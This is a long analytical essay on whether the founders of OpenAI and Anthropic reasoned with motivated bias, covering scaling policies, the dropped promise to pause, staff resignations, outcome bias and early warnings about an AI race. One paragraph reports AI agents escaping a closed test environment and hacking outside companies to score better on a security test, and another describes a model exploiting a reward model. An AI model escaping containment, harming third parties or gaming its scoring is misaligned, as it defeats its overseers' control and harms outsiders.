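The coalition thought the outcome was much better than the proposal but still a significant downgrade from the old structure. It pointed out that the two boards had the same members, with one exception. It also worried that the extra shares would reward the nonprofit for speed. Another critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

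Officials who could threaten to go to court got written powers that seven years of board seats and charters had not secured. The founders deserve some credit, since the officials could step in only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. An ordinary start-up would not have needed their permission. But the founders had expected the nonprofit to restrain the company on its own, and it needed the state's help to keep part of its power.

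### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence the industry by example. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules of the form "if a model can do this, we must first have these protections". For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would require stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic hoped for what it called a race to the top, in which other companies would feel pressed to match its policy and governments would later turn the rules into law.

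Some of what Anthropic expected happened. Reviewing the policy two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies had copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. Meta and Musk's xAI published frameworks only in 2025, and critics consider xAI's primitive. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act came later, and all call for frontier developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also treats the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

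It is less clear how much of this Anthropic caused. Karnofsky and METR had developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it to companies. Before its AI safety summit that November, the British government asked the leading labs to set out such policies. So the labs might have published something even if Anthropic hadn't gone first. But Anthropic had a strong model and a finished policy, which made it harder for its rivals to call such policies impractical, and an outside group could not have done that.

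The laws also require less than the original policy did. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The public will learn what a company plans to do, but the company will still choose most of the plan. In 2024 California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the parts that let the state act before harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. New York legislator Alex Bores has since accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

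Anthropic can also point to restraint that put it at a disadvantage. In 2022 it held back its first chatbot, which gave OpenAI the chance to release one first. It also sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A company that wanted only growth would probably have given way. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's caution sometimes changes what it does. They are weaker evidence for a race to the top, because that requires rivals to follow, and OpenAI released a chatbot after Anthropic held its own back.

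### What should happen when a forecast fails

If motivated reasoners tend to keep doing the same thing and change their arguments for it, then how people respond to a failed forecast can be a test for motivated reasoning. The test doesn't require knowing what would have happened otherwise, because the early statements, the later events and the response are all on record.

Carrying on after a forecast fails is mild evidence that a person's reasoning was biased, and changing course is much stronger evidence that it wasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with biased reasoning carry on 90% of the time after a forecast fails, while honest forecasters carry on half the time, because new facts sometimes support the old course. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely should put the chance of bias at 64% after seeing a person carry on, and at 17% after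 seeing a person change course.

That holds for changes that require a sacrifice. A company that drops a rule limiting its growth has also changed course, but in the direction its investors were already pushing it.

OpenAI's record is mixed. It became less open once it was ahead, though its leaders had already planned this privately. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), Altman left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other labs on safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The Charter was still on the company's website in June, and the settlement with Delaware still requires the company to follow it. OpenAI also took a failed forecast of harm as a reason to release more. Altman called the company's early worry about GPT-2 misplaced and credited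 it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing each model so that society can adapt.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Stopping training is expensive, so this counts as a real change, though it was short and came about only because of an accident.

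### Anthropic's wish to stay behind the frontier

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would not push AI capabilities forward. One was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. By one critic's account, he thought the company had an explicit policy against advancing the frontier. When the critic raised this with employees, some said that not advancing the frontier had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. By late 2026 its models were among the strongest in the world.

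An honest forecaster could defend the change. Holding back made sense while it might delay a race. After ChatGPT the race was under way, so a lab that stayed behind would lose access to the systems it wanted to study and would barely slow anyone else down. But the same facts also suited a company that wanted to grow. The test can't separate these explanations because Anthropic never published its original intention as a forecast, with conditions for abandoning it. We do know that some supporters put in money or years of work with a mistaken idea of the plan, and that their mistake helped the company.

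Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, also invested in Anthropic. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He discussed the Anthropic investment with Yudkowsky beforehand, and hesitated because it might seem to endorse the company. Dai declined to invest partly for that reason. Tallinn still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused, since he believes the founders would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists. He has kept his policy, but he calls the criticism fair and says he is open to a better one. His reason could well be true, but an investor could say the same about nearly any popular company.

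### The promise to pause

The clearest case for the test is a written promise by Anthropic. In the first versions of its scaling policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time such a trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competition. Third, the policy would soon require some protections that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report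 on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". The company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition can't be the new fact, because OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, and its founders had started the company because they expected less careful rivals. Anthropic did discover that the thresholds were ambiguous, but that could justify either applying the rule or rewriting it. In May 2025, when Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, it took the cautious option and switched on the stronger protections, at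 what it calls a reasonable cost. The same caution at the next level might have meant stopping for years. Uncertainty led the company to apply the rule while the burden was manageable, and to rewrite it before the burden became very heavy.

Karnofsky has a better defence than the one about competition. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, when he was already married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and led the work on the new version of the policy. He says the policy always allowed for revision, and that he never meant it to make careful companies stop while others carried on. He thinks that if one company paused when nobody could prove the danger was high, it would do little for safety, and the public would probably see it as crying wolf. He also thinks the old rules drew staff towards a few dramatic security measures and away from duller work that mattered more. He regrets how ambitious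 the original design was and takes significant responsibility for the change.

This is what an honest correction would look like, and Anthropic did publish a list of what had worked and what hadn't, which few companies do. It also replaced the promise with reports on the risks of its models, published every three to six months. Some get outside review, and METR has already disagreed in public with part of one. But Karnofsky's argument could have been made in 2023. A lab founded on the belief that others would race ahead had no obvious reason to promise to stop alone, and if pausing alone is useless, the promise was a mistake from the start.

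In the meantime the promise helped the company a lot. One critic recalls that when he doubted Anthropic's vaguer assurances, employees told him the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Anthropic made the change openly and before the promise had stopped anything, so it didn't violate the policy in secret, but the promise also never made it pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between version 3.0 and 8 July, compared with three revisions in the two and a half years before version 3.0.

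Anthropic kept building and changed its reasons, which by the test is mild evidence of bias. But it has also asked for limits that would bind it. In June 2026 it urged an industry-wide pause in development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Over the following months, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI down. They wrote that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, answered that "the Chinese won't pause".

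A company can consistently keep building while asking for a joint slowdown if it believes that only a joint slowdown would help, but it could also do so because it doesn't want to stop and knows that the government will refuse. What the companies do to get the rule they ask for, including what their lobbyists say in private, would help show which is true. On that point, Bores' complaint about OpenAI counts against the company's sincerity. If Washington ever offered a binding slowdown, the companies' response would be far better evidence than their present statements.

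### People who left, and people who went back

Individuals have changed course more clearly than companies have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI came closer. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. Irving left DeepMind to become chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Irving and Christiano both left leading AI companies for jobs that paid less and carried no stake in who won the race, and this fits an honest change of mind about where they could be useful.

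Then, in September 2026, Christiano returned to OpenAI, joining its nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced. He also attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. He is keeping his government post but will stay out of all model evaluations there and anything else that concerns OpenAI. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

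This resembles the bet Open Philanthropy made in 2017, but Karnofsky came with a grant and an understanding, while Christiano's committee can halt releases, a power that two attorneys general can enforce. Christiano also said publicly, before starting, what he thinks is wrong. If OpenAI's safety doesn't improve, outsiders will be able to ask whether the committee used its power and why he stayed. The committee can't rely on the loyalty of the staff, which decided the 2023 board dispute.

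Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a post described in *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his. He still had equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. According to CTech, he thinks preventing a global race may eventually require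 a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon gave something up by changing his mind, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. But his claim was more a prediction about Anthropic than an account of something he had witnessed, and four months is a short time to study a company. His remark about paranoia bears more directly on motivated reasoning, because believing that a worse rival is about to win makes the second premise, "we would build or steer it more safely", feel urgent. Mrinank Sharma, who led work on safeguards at Anthropic and resigned early in 2026, made a similar observation about himself. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, though he named no particular decision.

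Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His case is hard to classify with the test. Staying counts slightly towards bias, but he gave no comfortable new reason for it. He repeated the fear that had brought him there and said that the work was failing, which would be odd if he were fooling himself. He may simply think that the work is more necessary when it is going badly. Critics would answer that this reasoning would justify staying however the work went.

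Resignations are also a poor sample of employees' views. The few people who resign publicly get most of the attention, while thousands stay without explaining why, and others leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Even a large wave of departures would mostly show how employees judge their companies now, and would be weak evidence of whether the founders reasoned honestly in 2015 or 2021.

### The statement against Anthropic

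On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence warning that Amodei signed in 2023, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers work on AI safety and others want AI to go faster, so they are unlikely to have all meant the same thing by "safe".

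In September Anthropic had said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its call for a joint pause partly answers the accusation of hypocrisy, because a company can warn about a race and still believe that leaving it would make things worse, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the broken promise. A company that asks the public to trust its judgment in a race needs people to believe what it says it will do under pressure, and Anthropic removed the commitment before the pressure arrived.

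The statement also uses a different standard from the founders'. They claimed that Anthropic would be safer than its rivals, which could be true even if Anthropic is unsafe. A bad absolute score doesn't refute the case for entry for someone who cares only about lowering the total risk, because they would judge Anthropic against OpenAI, Google and xAI. But that comparison hardly matters to someone who objects to imposing the risk without consent.

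## What could have been known at the time, and how outcome bias enters

The people who signed the statement against Anthropic in November 2026 knew about ChatGPT, the firing of Altman and the dropped promise to pause. The founders and funders knew none of this when they made their decisions. Most critics wrote knowing what came later, but a fair critic has to judge those decisions on what people knew or could have found out beforehand.

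Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias leads them to think the result was easier to predict than it was. A person can have one without the other. For example, you can remember that a gambler had an 80% chance of winning and still think he was foolish to bet because he lost.

### Rating the same decision with two results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. When the operation succeeded, the students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85. When it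 killed the man, they gave the same decision −0.05. Over all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70.

The students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Afterwards the experimenters asked eight of them whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one wasn't sure, but those seven had still shown the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

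In another experiment, 40 people judged gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won it.

That last result matters for AI companies because nobody can find out how the alternative would have gone. Someone judging the founding of Anthropic has to imagine the world without it, and what they imagine will probably affect how well they think the founders reasoned.

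In a further experiment, 29 students judged the doctor as well as the decision by predicting how competent the doctor would be in future. They knew that somebody else performed the operation and that the doctor had only the information they had read. Even so, in five of the six pairs they rated the doctor as more competent after a good result, though the average difference was only about three points out of 100.

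Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The decision scored 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original study. Among the 44 people who thought that outcomes should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96.

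Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was above 4. Baron and Hershey's students mostly accepted the rule that outcomes shouldn't count but broke it, whereas most people in the larger group didn't accept the rule, though they may have interpreted the question more loosely. Aiyer and colleagues used a single medical case, and every participant knew the result, so we can't tell from their data whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

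In the classic study of hindsight bias, published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible endings. He told some groups which ending was true, naming a different one to each, and told other people nothing. Each group rated its ending as more likely than the untold people did. When he asked people who had been told an ending to estimate what those who didn't know it would have said, they still guessed too high, so they couldn't put the knowledge aside. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the story they thought had mattered.

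Anyone who reads the OpenAI founders' emails today is in much the same position as Fischhoff's subjects. The lines about bidding wars stand out, and it takes some effort to remember that in early 2016 they were a few worried remarks among many cheerful ones.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey think it is sometimes reasonable to consider outcomes when judging decisions. If you know nothing about a decision except that a space shuttle blew up, you can reasonably start by suspecting that somebody decided badly, because the people in charge knew things that you don't. The outcome is a clue to what they knew, especially when they have a motive to hide it. Outcomes also teach people about similar future cases, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps you estimate how many are red.

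By this reasoning, outsiders could learn more about OpenAI from its results while its founders' reasons were private. The lawsuit and OpenAI's publications have since made many of those reasons public, so critics can examine them directly and have less need to infer them from outcomes. Outcomes are still useful where people never wrote down their forecasts, as with most of the forecasts about rivals.

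### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that results can properly affect how much blame a person deserves, even if they don't affect how well the person reasoned. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel's example is a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. If he can't stop in time and kills a child who runs into the road, people blame him far more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely. The only difference between the two drivers was outside their control. Nagel saw no tidy solution, because it seems plain that people should answer only for what they control, and equally plain that the first driver has more to answer for.

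He also wrote about people who risk other people's lives for a good cause. A man who starts a revolution against a tyrant knows that success will justify him, but that if he fails he will be responsible for much useless suffering. Founders of AI companies who think their product might kill everyone, and build it to make that less likely, are in a similar position.

Williams's example is a painter modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice. But not every failure would count against it. If an injury on the journey ended his painting, nobody would learn whether he had the talent. If he painted for years and the work was poor, he would have been wrong about the talent on which he had staked everything.

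This distinction applies to the founders' claim that they would build AI more safely than others. Suppose Anthropic lost its place at the frontier because a war cut off its supply of chips. That failure wouldn't bear on whether the founders were right to think they were careful. If Anthropic stayed at the frontier but cut corners, the founders would have been wrong about themselves. Like the painter, they could find out only by going ahead.

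Williams added that even a successful Gauguin might be unable to justify himself to the family he left. The public in the AI case is like that family, except that it includes everyone. The driver with bad brakes was negligent before he met anyone on the road. Similarly, if it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent, then someone who does so has already done wrong, even if no catastrophe has happened so far.

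### Nothing final has happened yet

The catastrophe these people feared has not happened, so nobody can yet commit outcome bias about the final result. Even that result would tell us little about whether a newcomer should have entered. The founders of the invented newcomer from earlier think they lower the risk from 20% to 18.5%. Suppose a critic thinks they raise it to 21.5%, and an observer starts out thinking both views equally likely. If the catastrophe happens, the observer should give the critic's view a probability of 21.5 / (21.5 + 18.5), or about 54%. If it never happens, the probability should be 78.5 / (78.5 + 81.5), or about 49%.

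We now know how some of the forecasts turned out. The race became more intense, OpenAI became less open, its nonprofit kept less control than the founders had promised, and a board seat achieved little. Calling those forecasts wrong is not outcome bias, because the outcome is what tests a forecast, though a wrong forecast may still have been the best anyone could have made.

One wrong forecast also reveals little about the forecaster. Someone whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time is doing very well, and still misses three in ten. Concluding from a single miss that a founder was vain or dishonest repeats the students' mistake of marking down the doctor's competence, but more harshly. It is better to check the record for whether people at the time saw the problem coming, and on what grounds.

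### The warnings of 2015 to 2017

Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015, within a week of OpenAI's launch. He imagined a group of rich and clever people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car engine parts and post the instructions to every household. But any mistake in building the bomb destroys half the planet.

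He argued that publishing a system lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon it is used. A careful team may want years to test it, but anyone else can download and run it.

Alexander thought OpenAI's plan made good sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. His warning was for a world in which control is difficult and AI could go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. He also argued that the danger the founders feared was smaller than they thought, since Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopoly and then lost ground to Apple and Google. He added that the government could break up a company that used AI to grow too powerful, and that even a world run by Google would be better than human extinction.

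Progress has so far been much more gradual than in Alexander's scenario, according to Ngo's *What just happened?*, and Christiano had argued in 2018 that it would be. OpenAI also stopped publishing its strongest models long before anyone could use one to destroy the world. So the disaster Alexander described hasn't occurred, and readers who now credit him with predicting the race are partly using hindsight. He wrote about the race as something already under way, since people in the field had told him that teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone expected. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", and he ended by hoping that its founders knew something he didn't. Although he was one of their earliest critics, his account gives some support to their first premise, that someone will build it anyway.

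Demis Hassabis soon sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name when it released the correspondence. According to the text published by Internal Tech Emails, he told Musk that open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea", warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Hassabis had his own reasons to make OpenAI look reckless, since Musk had helped to found it as a counterweight to DeepMind, but his motives don't affect Alexander's argument. The email shows that OpenAI's leaders had a serious objection in front of them within a month of the launch, so it wasn't something critics thought of only later. Sutskever answered it on 2 January 2016, in a passage that VentureBeat and others have quoted, by conceding that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI. He addressed only openness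 and didn't discuss whether one more strong lab would make the others hurry.

The founders had evidence on that point too, some of it from their own choices. They had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. They announced ten times the planned sum to look strong beside Google, so even without hindsight they had good reason to expect that Google would notice.

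Nick Bostrom, whose writing on superintelligence many of the people around OpenAI had read, circulated *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2016. He distinguished openness about science, source code and capabilities from openness about safety methods and a developer's goals. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good in the long term too. But sharing science and code could do harm later by bringing competitors closer together, because the winner of a close race might be a developer that had skipped every safety measure that took time or reduced performance. He added that whether openness is desirable might depend on whether one cares mainly about people alive today, who could gain from getting AI sooner, or about all future generations.

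OpenAI's private plan to publish early and share less later fits this analysis fairly well. So the founders' thinking on openness was about as good as the best available at the time, even if they were less candid with the public than with each other.

The founding of OpenAI is harder to defend on those grounds. Ben Hoffman attacked it directly in 2017 in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that before OpenAI, DeepMind was far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it thought it was close to something dangerous. Once it had a credible rival, stopping meant risking its lead. Each lab trusts itself more than the other, so each will be tempted to skip steps to get there first. Hoffman concluded that competition made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

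That argument of Hoffman's assumed both labs were on the path to superintelligence, but he thought they probably weren't. If they weren't, he expected OpenAI to do harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from long-term alignment research. Newcomers who had heard about the dangers of AI and wanted to help would find that the best-known organisation in the field spent most of its effort making AI more capable.

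He also reported that many people worried about AI risk had tried to give him the best case for OpenAI, but that he had found nobody who would say they personally thought founding it had been a good idea. His acquaintances were not a random sample, and he admitted that his opinion might change a lot. Still, his report suggests that some people who shared the founders' fears already thought the plan looked bad.

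Few of the early replies took up Hoffman's argument about the race, though one reader brought up the unilateralist's curse. One person described a friend in a leading machine learning group who was less afraid of superintelligence than of being killed by someone from the forum, and said that most researchers thought people worried about AI risk were cranks. Hoffman answered that violence against researchers would make humanity even less safe, and the discussion moved on to death threats.

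Another reply illustrates expert opinion in 2017, three years before OpenAI released GPT-3. The writer had worked at a machine learning start-up where people argued about superintelligence over lunch. But their models struggled with basic language understanding, and none of them could see how fixing such problems would suddenly produce a general intelligence.

Anyone who thought AGI was distant had little reason to fear OpenAI or to found it, because there was plenty of time. The founders thought most experts were wrong about timing and that AGI might be close, so they had more reason than those experts to worry about speeding it up.

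The same standard applies to the critics' forecasts as to the founders'. The table sets out how the warnings have fared.

| Warning | Who gave it | What has happened so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing AI lets the most careless person set the pace | Alexander in 2015, then Hassabis | Companies have given away strong models and there has been no catastrophe; OpenAI closed up early |
| Sharing science and code brings rivals closer together | Bostrom, 2016 | The race became closer, but the leading labs had largely stopped sharing by then |
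| A second strong lab makes DeepMind hurry | Hoffman, 2017 | DeepMind followed OpenAI into large language models |
| OpenAI's work probably won't lead to superintelligence, but will draw support away from alignment | Hoffman, 2017 | Language models became the main route to today's strongest systems; alignment research grew, much of it inside the companies |

Hoffman's title looks better today than his forecast. He described the race well but thought it was the less likely danger. A reader who remembers only the title will think the outcome was more obvious in 2017, even to Hoffman, than it was.

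### Why the choices could look reasonable

The strongest evidence that the RLHF work looked sensible at the time is Yudkowsky's reported praise for it. A commenter on *What just happened?* told Ngo that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper, even though he had cried over the creation of OpenAI. Another commenter corrected this, saying that he had praised a follow-up in which OpenAI researchers trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts.

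A well-known weakness of RLHF is that the main model can learn to exploit mistakes in the second model, which predicts what people will like. The researchers guarded against this by penalising the main model for straying too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. When they varied the strength of the penalty, they found that with a very weak one the main model began to write bad summaries that the second model still rated highly.

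Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had admired. He called such foresight unprecedented at the time and said it was still unusual for people to imagine what might break before they saw it break.

This praise moved Ngo "a bit" towards calling the work "a reasonable bet at the time", though he added that he and Yudkowsky have rather different ideas of good science.

Yudkowsky was praising the quality of the research, not its effect on the race. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the follow-up also made the method look ready for use in products. So one paper was both a model of careful safety research and a step toward ChatGPT. In 2020, readers could easily see the careful research but not the commercial consequence. Readers who know about ChatGPT may find it hard to believe that anyone could have read that paper and thought mainly about safety.

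Christiano's forecasts about the technology were also good. Ngo says Christiano has so far been right about gradual progress and about how far developers could get without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Someone choosing between Christiano's research plan and MIRI's in 2018 had sound reasons to prefer Christiano's.

The scarcity of public critics is weaker evidence. Another forum post asked in August 2020 whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risk of extinction, but there were few such discussions before ChatGPT. Hoffman's private conversations, and the reluctance of people inside the labs to criticise powerful colleagues, suggest that many had doubts they didn't share publicly, though the lack of discussion could also mean that most informed people thought the choices were fine.

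People could also foresee more as time went on. When Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, nobody had seen how a safety-minded AI company would develop. OpenAI's founders had one example, DeepMind, which they already distrusted. By 2021 Anthropic's founders had spent years inside a lab that began as a nonprofit with safety as its stated purpose, and had left because they thought money was changing it. They knew more than anyone before them about how such a plan could fail. Ngo adds that Amodei helped create the problem by racing on OpenAI's behalf, then set out to solve it by racing on Anthropic's. Under Alexander's rule about broken norms, Anthropic's founders deserve less blame than the earlier founders because the race had started by 2021, but they have less of an excuse when judged by what they could have foreseen.

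### Four mistakes or one?

One wrong forecast proves little, but the people in this dispute made several, usually erring in the direction that let them go ahead. How strongly that suggests biased reasoning depends on whether the errors were independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biased reasoner errs in the self-serving direction 60% of the time and a fair reasoner 25% of the time. Each such error is then 2.4 times as likely to come from a biased reasoner as from a fair one, if both were equally likely to begin with. Four independent errors raise the ratio to about 33 to 1 (2.4⁴), so someone who began by thinking bias and fairness equally likely should now be about 97% sure of bias. But if all four errors follow from one mistaken assumption, they count as a single error, and the same person should be about 71% sure.

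Many of the arguments seem to rest on the assumption that AGI was coming at much the same pace whoever built it. Altman started from this assumption in his first email to Musk in 2015. According to Karen Hao's book, which Ngo quotes, Amodei explained that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would arrive, so OpenAI prepared for it by studying systems that presented some of the same difficulties. Hao points out that this makes sense only if AGI is inevitable, and says OpenAI justified itself with variations of the argument for years. Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team defended its launch in terms of safety, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

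If that assumption is wrong, then a new lab does add haste, publishing RLHF does give rivals something they would otherwise have lacked for a while, and releasing a chatbot does set off events that were not already under way. A fair person who made that assumption would have been wrong about all three.

The misjudgments about influence came from the belief that good intentions and a written commitment will hold up against money and competition. OpenAI's founders thought a nonprofit could hold a rich company to its purpose, Open Philanthropy thought a board seat would give it influence, and Anthropic thought it could promise to pause. All of them could have been right that AGI was inevitable and still been wrong about how much influence they would have.

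The record therefore looks more like two independent misses than one or four. Two misses give 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8 to 1, which would make the observer about 85% sure of bias. That is probably too high, for reasons unrelated to the founders' honesty.

Selection makes self-serving mistakes weaker evidence of bias. Because of the unilateralist's curse and the optimizer's curse, even fair people who go ahead with a plan tend to have overestimated it. If fair people who start labs err in the self-serving direction 50% of the time instead of 25%, each such mistake favors bias over fairness by only 1.2 to 1. Even four independent mistakes would then favor bias by only about 2 to 1.

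Critics also remember the misses more than the other forecasts. A forecast that doesn't err in the self-serving direction is evidence of fairness, because fair people produce one 75% of the time and biased people 40%. Counting four such forecasts with four misses would lower the ratio favoring bias from 33 to about 2.7.

| How the observer counts | Odds in favour of bias |
| --- | --- |
| Four independent misses | 33 to 1 |
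| Two independent misses | 5.8 to 1 |
| Four independent misses and four forecasts without a self-serving error | 2.7 to 1 |
| Four misses that share one assumption | 2.4 to 1 |
| Four independent misses, if half of fair entrants' forecasts err the same way | 2.1 to 1 |

Not every correct forecast deserves this credit, though. Amodei was right that computing power would bring most of the progress, but that forecast also suited someone who wanted to build very large models. A biased person would have made the same forecast as a fair one, so it doesn't help show whether he was biased. Open Philanthropy's correct forecast that OpenAI would be influential has the same weakness, because it was a reason to make the grant. Christiano's admission that he had misjudged the size of model his methods needed by a factor of a hundred is more useful, because he volunteered it even though it weakened his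 own case.

The warnings are evidence for the other side. People can innocently pick up a shared assumption from their friends, but it is more suspicious if they keep it after hearing a good argument against it and don't answer that argument. OpenAI's leaders did answer Alexander's objection to openness, and largely accepted it. They seem to have had no comparable answer on the race, although by the end of February 2016 they had written to each other about DeepMind's counteroffers and about getting "whipped".

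The odds in the table also describe a group, and each person in it made only some of the mistakes. Open Philanthropy's misjudgment about a board seat doesn't make Altman more suspect. Only a few people took part in more than one of the decisions. Karnofsky, for example, arranged the grant to OpenAI and later helped to develop the idea behind Anthropic's promise to pause. Both disappointed him, and he has publicly regretted the second. But both rested on the hope that a company would bind itself, so in his case the two mistakes are one.

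## Which remedy follows from which diagnosis

The right remedy depends on what went wrong, and a remedy for the wrong fault can do harm. Amodei and his colleagues thought money was changing OpenAI, and their remedy was to start a company run by more careful people. But if the problem was the kind of reasoning that leads worried people to start AI companies, they repeated the mistake by starting another one.

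### If the moral reasoning was wrong

Someone who thinks the founders had no right to risk strangers' lives will want a fixed rule, such as a ban on building any system the builder believes could kill everyone. A researcher who accepts such a rule doesn't have to work out whether her employer is more careful than its rivals, because the answer wouldn't change what she may do.

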